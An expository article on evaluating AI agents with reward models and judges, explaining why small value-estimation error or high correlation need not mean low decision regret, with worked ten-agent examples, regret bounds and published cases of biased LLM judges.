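# Value-estimation error and decision regret: why a reward model can predict agents' average values well and still choose the wrong agent

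## What is the difference between predicting agents' values and choosing a good agent?

A reward model is a learned function that scores what an agent does, and it stands in for the real outcome when that outcome is slow or expensive to observe. One way to judge the model is to measure the gap between its scores and how well the agents really perform, which is called the value-estimation error. Another is to use the scores to choose an agent, usually the one with the highest score, and measure how much worse it is than the best agent available, which is called the decision regret. A model with a small error can still lead to a large regret, and a model with a large error leads to no regret if it still gives the best agent the highest score.

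Here, an agent is any fixed system that acts on tasks, such as a controller for a robot arm, a language model that repairs software, or a rule for treating patients. The same language model with a different prompt counts as a different agent, and so does each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, an agent in this sense is called a "policy".

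An agent's true value is the real outcome it achieves on average over a stated set of tasks. Where every task ends in success or failure, this is the success rate, so a value of .80 means four successes in five. Where rewards arrive step by step, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the standard definition:

V = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over all the randomness in a run, and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

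Which agent is best can depend on whether we compare agents by their average score or by how often they win. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two computer programs, one that always scores .60 and another that scores .61 with probability .51 and otherwise 0. The erratic program wins 51% of the comparisons, but its average score is about .31. Regret here means a loss of average value, so the steady program is the right choice.

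### Why teams use a score in place of real trials

Measuring agents' true values is expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running three leading language models once through several benchmarks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost between $715 and $935 per model, and SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. A team with ten candidates has to pay for ten such runs, and pay again after it changes a prompt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for one agent on eight other benchmarks.

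Testing robots also takes people's time. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), a comparison of six robot policies, the operator's hours grow about linearly with the number of tasks and trials, because someone has to reset the objects, watch the run and record the result. Automation can reduce this work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, cites AutoEval, which ran about 850 robot episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. But *No Free Checker* (2026) describes how AutoEval uses a learned classifier to determine from the final scene whether the robot succeeded, so even a trial on real hardware can rely on a learned estimate of the outcome.

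Testing candidates by running them is sometimes too slow or dangerous. Lee and colleagues study agents that write machine-learning programs, where one run can take hours and most runs end in a program the agent discards. Their reward model estimates which candidate programs would score higher, and three such agents finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster with it. Tang and Wiens (2021) point out in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that trying several untested treatment policies on real patients to see which works best may be unsafe.

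Reward models for text usually learn from human preferences between answers, whereas the model of Lee and colleagues learns from the results of running programs. A language model acting as judge, a simulator, or an off-policy estimator, which uses records of one agent's behaviour to estimate how well another would have done, can do the same job as a reward model. Here, "evaluator" means any of these, and the measures below apply to them all.

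Before relying on an evaluator, a team normally runs some agents both for real and in the evaluator, then compares the results. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) observes that this check usually yields a single correlation, which readers then treat as justification for using the evaluator to choose agents. The public code for SIMPLER, a simulator for robot manipulation, includes a recommendation to use its results for selecting checkpoints, based on a correlation and one other agreement statistic. Neither SIMPLER nor the later robotics papers Viola cites for the same practice state how much value could be lost by choosing this way.

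### Measuring error and agreement

Suppose there are K agents in the candidate pool. Write vᵢ for the true value of agent i and sᵢ for the score the evaluator gives it. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

MAE = (1/K) Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|

The mean squared error squares each miss before averaging:

MSE = (1/K) Σ (sᵢ − vᵢ)²

Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones, so Fu and colleagues preferred the absolute error to keep a few outliers from dominating.

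Correlations measure agreement in a looser sense. With s̄ and v̄ for the average score and the average true value, the Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

The Pearson correlation r runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 when the scores, plotted against the true values, lie on any rising straight line, even if the scores differ from the true values. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves r unchanged.

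The Spearman correlation looks only at order. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the Pearson correlation between two lists of ranks, one by score and one by true value. If no two agents tie, and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks, it reduces to:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (K(K² − 1))

Fu and colleagues describe a correlation between rankings, but their printed formula uses the values themselves, so anyone who implements it literally will compute Pearson's r. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) gives the formula with ranks.

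None of these quantities can be more exact than the "true" values used to calculate them, which are averages over a finite number of runs. Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to estimate its true value, and Paine and colleagues ran each for 100. With 100 trials, a success rate near .80 has a standard error of about .04.

### Measuring what a choice loses

The usual rule for choosing is to take the agent with the highest score. Call that agent a:

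a = arg maxᵢ sᵢ

Regret = maxᵢ vᵢ − vₐ

Regret is the true value of the best agent minus the true value of the chosen one. It is never negative, and it is zero when the chosen agent is the best or tied for best. The scores affect regret only by determining which agent is chosen. Viola calls this choice of a single agent for all tasks "deployment". Routing, which means choosing an agent separately for each task, has its own regret.

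Often a team can afford a few real trials, just not enough for the whole pool. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, describe a recommendation service with many trained policies and room to test only a handful on live users. The evaluator then draws up a shortlist, and the relevant loss is regret@k:

Regret@k = maxᵢ vᵢ − max of vᵢ over the k agents with the highest scores

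This is the regret that remains if the team tests the k shortlisted agents accurately and keeps the best one. It equals the ordinary regret when k = 1 and never increases as k grows.

To compare results across tasks with different reward scales, researchers divide regret by a reference value, but they don't all use the same one. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides by the true value of the best agent minus that of the worst. Fu and colleagues get the same figure by rescaling all values so that the worst agent is at 0 and the best at 1. Paine and colleagues divide by the value of the best agent alone, as does the study of brain-stimulation controllers. Both versions are called "normalised regret", so two published figures may not be comparable. Dividing by the best value makes little sense when that value is near zero or negative, and dividing by the gap between best and worst makes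 the result depend on how bad the worst candidate is. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still reports normalised regret@1, along with absolute error and rank correlation.

### Ten agents and two reward models

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two reward models, M and N, score ten agents. The second column below gives the agents' success rates, which are assumed to be exact.

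| Agent | True value | Score from M | Score from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | .69 | .95 |
| 2 | .60 | .71 | .75 |
| 3 | .55 | .55 | .70 |
| 4 | .50 | .50 | .65 |
| 5 | .45 | .45 | .60 |
| 6 | .40 | .40 | .55 |
| 7 | .35 | .35 | .50 |
| 8 | .30 | .30 | .45 |
| 9 | .25 | .25 | .40 |
| 10 | .20 | .20 | .35 |

Model M is exactly right about eight agents. It scores agent 1 too low by .11 and agent 2 too high by .11, which gives:

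MAE = (.11 + .11) / 10 = .022

MSE = (.0121 + .0121) / 10 = .00242

For the Pearson correlation, note that the true values average .44 and so do M's scores, because the two misses cancel. The squared deviations from .44 add up to .2940 for the true values and .2742 for the scores. In the sum of products, agents 1 and 2 contribute .36 × .25 + .16 × .27 = .1332 and the other eight contribute .1388, which makes .2720. Hence:

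r = .2720 / √(.2940 × .2742) = .2720 / .2839 = .958

M's ranking differs from the true one only in that agents 1 and 2 have changed places. Each has a rank difference of 1, so the squared differences add up to 2:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 12/990 = .988

An average miss of about two percentage points, with correlations of .96 and .99, would look excellent in most validation reports. But M's highest score, .71, belongs to agent 2:

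Regret = .80 − .60 = .20

On a thousand tasks, the team that follows M gets about 200 fewer successes than it would with the best agent. An agent drawn at random from this pool has an expected value of .44 and an expected regret of .36, or 360 successes per thousand tasks. So although M predicts values accurately, choosing by it still loses more than half as many successes as choosing at random.

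A shortlist of two would have included the best agent, agent 1, which has the second-highest score, so regret@2 is 0. The normalised regret is .20/.60 = .33 when divided by the range and .20/.80 = .25 when divided by the best value. Adding an eleventh agent that never succeeds would increase the range to .80 and reduce the first figure to .25, although the team would still lose .20.

Model N gets every agent wrong by the same amount:

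MAE = (10 × .15) / 10 = .15

MSE = (10 × .0225) / 10 = .0225

Each of N's scores is .15 too high, so the average is .59 instead of .44. Each agent's deviation from the average is therefore the same as in the true values, and r = .2940/.2940 = 1. The ranks also match, so ρ = 1 − 0 = 1. Agent 1 has both N's highest score, .95, and the highest true value, .80, so the regret is .80 − .80 = 0.

N's absolute error is nearly seven times M's, and its squared error is more than nine times M's. A team that chose its reward model by either measure would pick M and then deploy the wrong agent.

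Correlation is not a reliable guide to a choice either, although both correlations favour N here. A third model could score agent 1 correctly at .80 and give the other nine their true values in reverse order, so that agent 2 gets .20 and agent 10 gets .60. Its Pearson correlation would be −.02 and its Spearman correlation −.45, yet it would pick agent 1 and have no regret. Spearman's ρ also doesn't measure how much value is lost when an agent is misranked. If agent 2's true value were .79 instead of .60, M's swap would still give a ρ of .988, but the regret would be only .01.

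Published validations can look much like M's. Shi and colleagues built a predictor that stops an agent's run once the outcome seems clear. Over 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, it shifted each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average and produced a ranking with a Spearman correlation of .991 to the full results. M's figures are 2.2 points and .988. The top three agents in Shi and colleagues' test kept their places, so a team that picked the agent with the highest score would have chosen the best one. Readers need the individual agents' ranks to know this, because they can't work it out from the average shift and the correlation.

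N also has a rough counterpart. Tang and Wiens scored 96 treatment policies for simulated sepsis patients on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. One of their estimators, which builds an approximate model of the environment from past records, consistently undervalued the policies and scored almost all of them close to 0, but its rank correlation with the true values was still .66. Unlike N's errors, its errors varied from policy to policy, and it only partly preserved the ranking.

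### Three questions for one score

Teams use an evaluator's score for three different purposes, and Yang and colleagues touch on all three when they explain why people estimate the value of an untested policy.

Predicting an agent's value means estimating how good that agent is. Someone forecasting its success rate, or the cost of its failures over the next year, needs scores close to the true values, and value-estimation error measures how close they are. M is the better of the two models for forecasting, because N's forecasts are always off by 15 points.

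When the question is which agent is best, only the consequence of the choice matters, and regret measures it. Tang and Wiens deliberately left mean squared error out of their results because, they argued, scores used for selection need only correlate well with true performance. M shows that even a good correlation may not be enough, but Tang and Wiens also reported regret. *π2vec* (2023), which presents a way of representing policies for offline selection, makes a similar distinction, using normalised absolute error for value estimation, and rank correlation and regret@1 for policy selection.

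Paine and colleagues kept absolute error among their selection metrics partly because zero error would mean a perfect ranking, and so no regret. The reverse does not hold, as N shows. When the error is above zero, only general bounds limit the regret.

The best of ten candidate agents may still fall short of the minimum standard that a hospital or factory sets for using one. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that relative values are enough to pick a policy, but whoever deploys it may still need an absolute measure of its quality to judge the cost and danger.

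Neither average error nor regret measures how well a model judges whether an agent meets a fixed standard. If the standard is a success rate of at least .70, only agent 1 meets it. M has an average error of .022, but it estimates agent 1's rate at .69 and agent 2's at .71, so it wrongly rejects agent 1 and wrongly approves agent 2. If the standard is .90, no agent meets it. N correctly identifies agent 1 as the best but wrongly approves it, because it estimates agent 1's success rate at .95 when the real rate is .80.

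Another reason regret doesn't show whether an agent is good enough to use is that it compares the agent only with the others in the pool. If agent 1 were removed, choosing agent 2 would have zero regret, even though agent 2 fails four tasks in ten and misses even the lower standard. To decide whether to use the chosen agent, the team needs an accurate estimate of its value on the same scale as the standard.

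## How much regret can a given estimation error allow?

Model M had a regret of .20 with an average error of only .022. Whether that was bad luck or expected depends on the most regret that an error of a given size can cause. The tightest simple limit on regret comes from the largest error on any single agent.

### When every estimate is close

Suppose every score is within e of the true value, so that |sᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ e for every agent i. Call the agent with the highest true value h and the agent with the highest score a. Then:

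vₐ ≥ sₐ − e, because a's score is at most e too high

sₐ ≥ sₕ, because a has the highest score

sₕ ≥ vₕ − e, because h's score is at most e too low

Together these give vₐ ≥ vₕ − 2e, so the regret is at most 2e. The factor of two comes from the worst case, which combines an overestimate of the chosen agent with an underestimate of the best one. For example, when e is .10, two agents with true values of .80 and .60 can both score .70, and a team that breaks the tie by choosing the worse agent has a regret of .20, the maximum allowed by the bound.

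The same steps show when a mistake is impossible. If agent h's value exceeds every other agent j's by more than 2e, then sₕ ≥ vₕ − e > vⱼ + e ≥ sⱼ, so h always gets the highest score. Model M's largest error is .11, which allows a regret of up to .22. Agent 1's lead of .20 was slightly too small to guarantee that M would choose it. Model N's errors of .15 allow a regret of up to .30, although its actual regret was zero.

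This argument holds for any number of agents, and *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to a whole class of policies. In practice, a team knows only that each estimate is probably close. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, handle this by adding up the chances that each estimate fails. If each of ten estimates has a 99% chance of being within .05 of the true value, there is at least a 90% chance that all ten are, in which case the regret is at most .10. A larger pool needs more data to reach the same confidence, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

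The 2e bound treats overestimates and underestimates alike. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) separates them:

Regret ≤ minᵢ [(vₕ − vᵢ) + (vᵢ − sᵢ)] + maxᵢ (sᵢ − vᵢ)

The first part is small if at least one good agent gets a fair score. The second part is the largest overestimate in the pool. For model M the two parts are .09 and .11, which add up to the .20 it lost. For N they are −.15 and .15, which add up to zero. The formula also shows why overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. If an otherwise perfect model scored agent 1 at 0, the team would deploy agent 2 and lose .20, but if it scored agent 10 at .85, the team would deploy the worst agent in the pool and lose .60.

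Accurate estimates are therefore enough for a good choice, though Model N shows that they aren't always necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing needs no less data than estimating. Their proof turns any reliable method of selection into a method of estimation. Suppose an agent has an unknown value between 0 and 1, and the method must choose between it and an alternative with a value of exactly .50. If the method picks the agent, the next alternative has a value of .75, and if not, .25. Each choice halves the range, so five choices narrow it to about .03. A method that could always choose well from little data could therefore also estimate well from little data, which is impossible in some problems. In their hardest cases, the number of recorded episodes must grow roughly as A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With two actions and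 21 steps, that is over a million. But Liu and colleagues also note that selection is sometimes trivial when estimation is hard, for example when all the candidates are equally good.

### When only the average error is small

Validation reports rarely give the largest error. They give an average, which can hide two large errors among many small ones.

The regret is vₕ − vₐ. Since sₐ is at least as high as sₕ, the underestimate of h and the overestimate of a must together cover this difference:

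|sₕ − vₕ| + |sₐ − vₐ| ≥ Regret

The absolute errors of all K agents add up to K × MAE, and this total includes the two above. Hence:

Regret ≤ K × MAE

For squared errors, the cheapest way to cover the difference is to split it equally, with an error of half the regret on each of the two agents. Their squares then add up to Regret²/2. The total over all agents is K × MSE, so K × MSE ≥ Regret²/2, and:

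Regret ≤ √(2K × MSE) = √(2K) × RMSE

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the MSE. An evaluator reaches both limits if it scores the best agent too low and a worse one too high, each by half the gap between them, and is exactly right about all the others. The two scores then tie, and the team loses the whole gap if it breaks the tie the wrong way. Model M comes close, with two errors of .11 where half the gap is .10:

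K × MAE = 10 × .022 = .22

√(2K × MSE) = √(20 × .00242) = .22

So M's loss of .20 was close to the worst that its average error permits.

These limits grow with the number of agents. If a hundred agents had the same MAE and MSE as M's ten, the MAE would allow a regret of up to 2.2, which is uninformative because success rates can't differ by more than 1, and the MSE would allow up to .70. To guarantee a regret of at most .05 among ten agents, the MAE has to be .005 or less, and few teams run enough real trials to measure an error that small.

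### What a correlation allows

For reports that give only a correlation, Viola calculated the largest regret that any evaluator with that correlation could cause when outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple version of this bound follows from the bound for squared errors.

Since stretching or shifting the scores changes neither r nor the agent that comes first, we can replace them, when r is positive, with the version that fits the true values best. Write S for the sum of the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. In a straight-line fit, the squared errors that remain add up to S(1 − r²), so:

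Regret²/2 ≤ S(1 − r²)

Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which makes S at most K/4. Substituting this gives:

Regret ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2)

For model M, r² is .918 and the bound is √(10 × .082/2) = .64. Knowing the true values as well would give S = .2940 and lower the bound to .22. The difference comes from not knowing how the agents' values are spread out.

Viola's sharper version of the formula lowers the limit on regret from .64 to about .61, and an evaluator can come fairly close to that. Suppose five of ten agents work, with true values of 1, .75, .75, .75 and .50, and the other five are broken and worth 0. An evaluator scores the broken agents 0 and the working ones .75, except that it gives .751 to the one worth .50. Its correlation with the true values is .958, the same as M's, though it distinguishes working agents from broken ones and almost nothing else. A team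 that follows it picks the agent worth .50 instead of the one worth 1, and loses .50.

Viola calls a correlation "vacuous" when it is compatible with the largest possible regret, 1, and proves that this happens unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K, where K is the number of agents. A correlation of .90 becomes vacuous at fifteen agents, and one of .95 at thirty. Guaranteeing a regret of at most .05 among ten agents requires an r of about .9998. Spearman's rank correlation gives an even weaker guarantee. M's Spearman correlation of .988 is vacuous, because swapping the top two of ten agents always gives .988, even if the best agent always succeeds and the second-best almost never does.

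These bounds apply to a single list of agents, as in the examples, and to routing, where they limit the average loss across tasks. Viola applied them to 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluators. None was high enough to guarantee a loss of five percentage points or less. The highest, .995 for five agents on one task, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

The robot papers compare at most eight agents each. Viola also examined 798 correlations from larger comparisons, and 766 of them were vacuous:

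| What the evaluator helps to choose | Options | Vacuous correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation systems | 10 to 20 | 673 of 702 |
| Training data for a language model | 25 | 10 of 13 |
| The best answer to a question, using a reward model | 32 | 70 of 70 |
| Neural network designs | 15,625 | 13 of 13 |

An evaluator can choose well even when its correlation puts no useful limit on regret. Among the 15,625 network designs, the best evaluator lost only .020 and the median one .054, but no one could have known this from the correlation alone.

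### The mean maximum rank violation

A correlation leaves so much room because it counts squared errors, while a team loses the gap itself. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which the developers of SIMPLER introduced, uses the gaps directly. For each agent, find all the others that the evaluator places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest true gap among these pairs. An agent with no wrong pairs gets 0. The MMRV is the average over agents and tasks:

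MMRV = (1/KT) Σₜ Σᵢ maxⱼ |vᵢₜ − vⱼₜ|

T is the number of tasks, vᵢₜ is agent i's true value on task t, and j runs over the agents that the evaluator ranks incorrectly relative to i.

To see how this limits regret, take one task on which the evaluator gives its single highest score to the wrong agent. It has ordered that agent and the best one wrongly, and the true gap between them is the regret. The best agent's term in the sum is therefore at least as large as the regret, and so is the chosen agent's. Since the K terms add up to K × MMRV:

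Regret ≤ K × MMRV/2

If several agents tie for the highest score, only the best agent's term is guaranteed to contribute to MMRV, so the bound on regret doubles to K × MMRV. With several tasks, the bound limits the average loss from routing each task to an agent separately, but it doesn't cover choosing one agent for all tasks.

Model M misorders only agents 1 and 2, whose true values differ by .20. Two of the ten terms averaged in the MMRV are therefore .20 and the rest are 0, so the MMRV is .04. The bound on regret is 10 × .04/2 = .20, which equals M's actual regret.

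Halving the MMRV halves the regret it allows, because its bound is linear. Halving 1 − r² reduces the correlation's simple bound by only about 30%. Viola found that, among the 47 robot validations that reported both statistics, the MMRV gave the tighter guarantee in 32 and the correlation in 4. But the MMRV guaranteed a loss of at most five points in only 7 of the 48 validations that reported it.

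The MMRV can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts mistakes among agents that nobody would choose. The earlier evaluator that scored agent 1 correctly and reversed the other nine has zero regret, but its MMRV of .28 would allow a regret of 1.40, which is more than is possible.

### Random errors usually cost less

All these bounds describe the worst evaluator that fits a reported number. Viola stresses that they are not probabilities, and that they cover many score tables that no real evaluator would produce. To find the expected loss, we need to assume something about how the errors arise.

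Suppose there are two agents with a true gap of g, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores then has mean g and standard deviation σ√2. The worse agent wins when the errors outweigh the gap, and a mistake costs g:

Chance of a mistake = Q(g/(σ√2))

Expected regret = g × Q(g/(σ√2))

Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For a gap of .05:

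| Noise σ | g/(σ√2) | Chance of a mistake | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .35 | 36% | .018 |
| .02 | 1.77 | 3.9% | .0019 |
| .01 | 3.54 | .02% | .00001 |

With the largest noise, the team does little better than it would by tossing a coin, which has an expected regret of .025. Reducing the noise to a fifth of that level cuts the expected regret to about a tenth. Then halving the noise cuts the regret by a factor of almost 200, because errors large enough to reverse the order become very rare.

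*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the trade-off behind these numbers for a system choosing between actions: a larger gap in value makes a mistake worse but less likely. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that noise causes substantial loss only when the gap is about as large as the noise. In the two-agent case, expected regret peaks at about .24σ, when the gap g is about 1.06σ. With noise of .02, expected regret never exceeds .005, whatever the gap.

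Usually a team doesn't know the gap in advance, and over many choices the gaps vary. If σ is small, serious confusion arises only in pairs with a gap of roughly σ or less. The share of such pairs is proportional to σ, and so is the cost of each mistake, which makes the expected regret proportional to σ². More exactly, if f is the highest value of the probability density of the gap, averaging over all gaps gives:

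Expected regret ≤ f ∫ g Q(g/(σ√2)) dg = fσ²/2

The integral runs over all gaps from 0 upwards. If the gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and .20, f is 5 and the limit is 2.5σ², which is .001 for noise of .02 and .00025 for noise of .01. For larger pools, Viola gets a limit of the same order by adding up the pairs, so the limit grows with the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2.

A correlation reflects little of this improvement. The regret it allows falls only in proportion to σ, so it overstates the expected regret most for the best evaluators. Viola added random errors to nine published tables of real outcomes. The correlation allowed about 31 times the expected regret when σ was .08 and about 180 times when σ was .01. Over the same change in σ, the MMRV's guarantee rose from 4.6 to 6.5 times the expected regret.

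The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and aren't biased toward any agent. If an evaluator overrates one weak agent by .20 every time, reducing the noise around that overestimate makes the mistake more certain.

### When close decisions are rare

The size of the gaps also matters when errors are not random. Suppose again that every estimate is within e of the truth, but that the system makes many separate choices, such as an action in each situation or an answer to each prompt. It can choose wrongly only where the best option is better than the next one by at most 2e. If few choices are that close, the average regret is much smaller than 2e.

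A margin condition is an assumption about how rare close choices are. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write Δ for the gap between the best action and the best of the actions that are worse than it, and assume that for every δ above 0:

P(0 < Δ ≤ δ) ≤ (δ/δ₀)^α

Here δ₀ is a positive constant, and a larger α means fewer close choices. With α = 0, the condition rules nothing out. With α = 1, halving δ halves the limit on the share of choices with gaps that small.

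Since a mistake costs at most 2e and is possible only where the gap is at most 2e:

Average regret ≤ 2e × (2e/δ₀)^α

If δ₀ is .50, α is 1 and e is .02, at most 8% of the choices have a gap of .04 or less, so the average regret is at most .04 × .08 = .0032. Without the condition, the limit would be .04. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same two steps for sequential decisions, with a further factor for mistakes in later decisions.

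Hu and colleagues assume only that each estimate is close with high probability. They find that regret falls as the estimation error to the power 1 + α, or as the square of the error when α = 1. They argue that α = 1 is typical when situations vary continuously, because the gap between two actions' values usually passes smoothly through zero where one overtakes the other. With finitely many situations and actions, the gap has a smallest positive value, and regret eventually falls exponentially as data accumulate, although that smallest gap may be tiny.

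They also ran a simulation in which a standard algorithm learned from 64 to 512 recorded steps. Regret fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of steps, as the new result predicts for α = 1. Earlier theory guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n. Four times the data therefore gave about a quarter of the regret, rather than the half expected at the earlier rate. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) gives similar results for policies that make one decision per case, and traces the idea to work on classification by Audibert and Tsybakov.

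Accurate estimates help less in situations where several actions are nearly as good as the best one. According to *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), if more than a negligible share of situations are like this, the chosen action can remain unstable even when the estimates are accurate everywhere.

For reward models that learn from human preferences, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, state the condition in terms of how clearly people prefer the best answer. They assume that the probability that a rater prefers the best answer to some other answer is at most 1/2 + t for no more than a share c × t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts. Here c is a constant, t is between 0 and 1/2, and α is between 0 and 1. A larger α again means fewer close calls, but it isn't on the same scale as the α of Hu and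 colleagues.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in this field, a rater prefers an answer whose reward is higher by u with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)). A reward gap of .20 gives 55%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. A team could check a condition stated as a preference probability by asking several raters to compare the same answers.

Luo and colleagues then prove that, for some constant C:

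Regret ≤ C × (squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α))

Without the margin condition, the exponent is 1/3, so squared error must fall by a factor of 1,000 to cut the regret bound by a factor of 10. The required reduction is a factor of 100 when α = .5 and approaches a factor of 10 as α approaches 1.

The margin condition helps less than this comparison suggests. The earlier bound for squared errors applies to each prompt separately. Averaging it over prompts gives a regret of at most √(2 × squared error), where the squared error is summed over the possible answers and averaged over prompts. This bound already has an exponent of 1/2 without assuming clear preferences. For small errors, Luo and colleagues' result improves on it only when α is above 0.5.

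*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that any positive gap in reward is larger than some fixed minimum. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, the total regret of a language model that keeps learning from new preferences stays below a fixed constant, however long training continues. The paper justifies the minimum gap by noting that people can hardly distinguish answers of nearly equal reward. This explains why preferences reveal little about very small gaps, but it doesn't show that the true rewards have none.

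## Which errors change the choice, and which do not?

A choice between agents depends only on the differences between their scores. Write eᵢ = sᵢ − vᵢ for the error in agent i's score. For any two agents i and j:

(sᵢ − sⱼ) − (vᵢ − vⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ

The error in the estimated difference is therefore the difference between the two agents' errors. Any part of the error that is the same for both agents, called the shared error, cancels. If agent i is better, the evaluator ranks j above i only when eⱼ − eᵢ is larger than i's true lead.

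Model N makes the same error on agents 1 and 2, so it gets the difference between their values exactly right. Model M's errors on them are −.11 and .11, so its estimate of the difference is off by .22, which is more than agent 1's lead of .20.

### Five kinds of error

The table below starts from perfect scores for the same ten agents and introduces one kind of error at a time. In the fourth row, agent 2's true value is .79 instead of .60.

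| Error | Average error | Agent 1's score | Highest other score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is .15 too high, as in model N | .150 | .95 | .75 | 0 |
| Every score is half the true value | .220 | .40 | .30 | 0 |
| Agents 6 to 10 get each other's scores, in reverse order | .060 | .80 | .60 | 0 |
| Agent 2, a close competitor, gets .02 too much | .002 | .80 | .81 | .01 |
| Agents 2, 5 and 8, which share a style, get .25 too much | .075 | .80 | .85 | .20 |

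Halving the scores produces the largest average error but no regret. Agent 1's error is −.40 and agent 2's is −.30. The .10 difference between these errors shrinks agent 1's lead from .20 to .10 but can't reverse it.

A judge that passes or fails each output rescales differences in this way if it is equally accurate on every agent. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the scaling factor as the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) plus its specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails), minus 1. With a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .95, the factor is .85, so a true difference of 2 points appears as 1.7.

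Rescaling still does harm indirectly when it shrinks the differences between agents, because random errors can reverse a small difference more easily than a large one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the rescaling factor for three language models that judged successive versions of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The median factor was between .19 and .38, depending on the judge, so a true improvement of five points would show up as one or two.

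Li also proves that a judge can treat both agents alike on every task and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a new version solves 10 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved. Its true gain is two points. If the factor is .50 on the newly solved tasks and .80 on the newly failed ones, the expected judged difference is (10 × .50 − 8 × .80)/100, a loss of 1.4 points.

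Errors in weak agents' scores don't change the choice unless one of those agents gets the highest score. For that to happen in the example, the evaluator would have to overrate agent 10 by more than .60, but agent 2 by only a little more than .20.

When two agents have nearly equal values, a tiny error is enough to change which one is chosen, but the chosen agent is then only slightly worse than the other. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that plan with a learned simulator. Arbitrarily small errors in predicting what happens next can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values. A simulator can also be completely wrong about what happens next and still give every policy's value exactly, for example if it always swaps two equally good outcomes.

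### Bias toward one kind of agent

The most dangerous error in the table is the bonus for a style. On average it is half as large as N's error, but it doesn't cancel when only one of the two agents being compared has the style.

Schultzberg gives an example in which a small bias is enough. A new version of a system raises the true success rate from .63 to .65. The judge has a specificity of .95 for both versions, but its sensitivity is .90 for the old version and .87 for the new one. It then reports these success rates:

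Old version: .90 × .63 + .05 × .37 = .5855

New version: .87 × .65 + .05 × .35 = .5830

A gain of two points now looks like a loss of a quarter of a point, however many tasks the team tests.

Li found a much larger reversal on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The instructions told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times in an average successful conversation, while GPT-4o didn't break it at all in more than half of its successful conversations. The judge cited the rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, but never when it rejected GPT-4o's. The official score checks only the final state of a database, so it doesn't count these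 violations. Someone who cares about the rule might agree with the judge, but by the official score, a team that chose GPT-4o would get a success rate about nine points lower.

A bias can also favour agents that really are better. On SWE-bench Verified, Li's three judges wrongly accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents. The rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the 35 agents, after adjusting for differences between tasks. This bias tends to widen true gaps, which doesn't harm a choice between a strong agent and a weak one but creates false confidence in close comparisons. All three judges' scores rose by 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, whereas the software tests showed a gain of 4 points, which was within the margin of error.

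*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a bias in the other direction. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer correct when they would have given it themselves.

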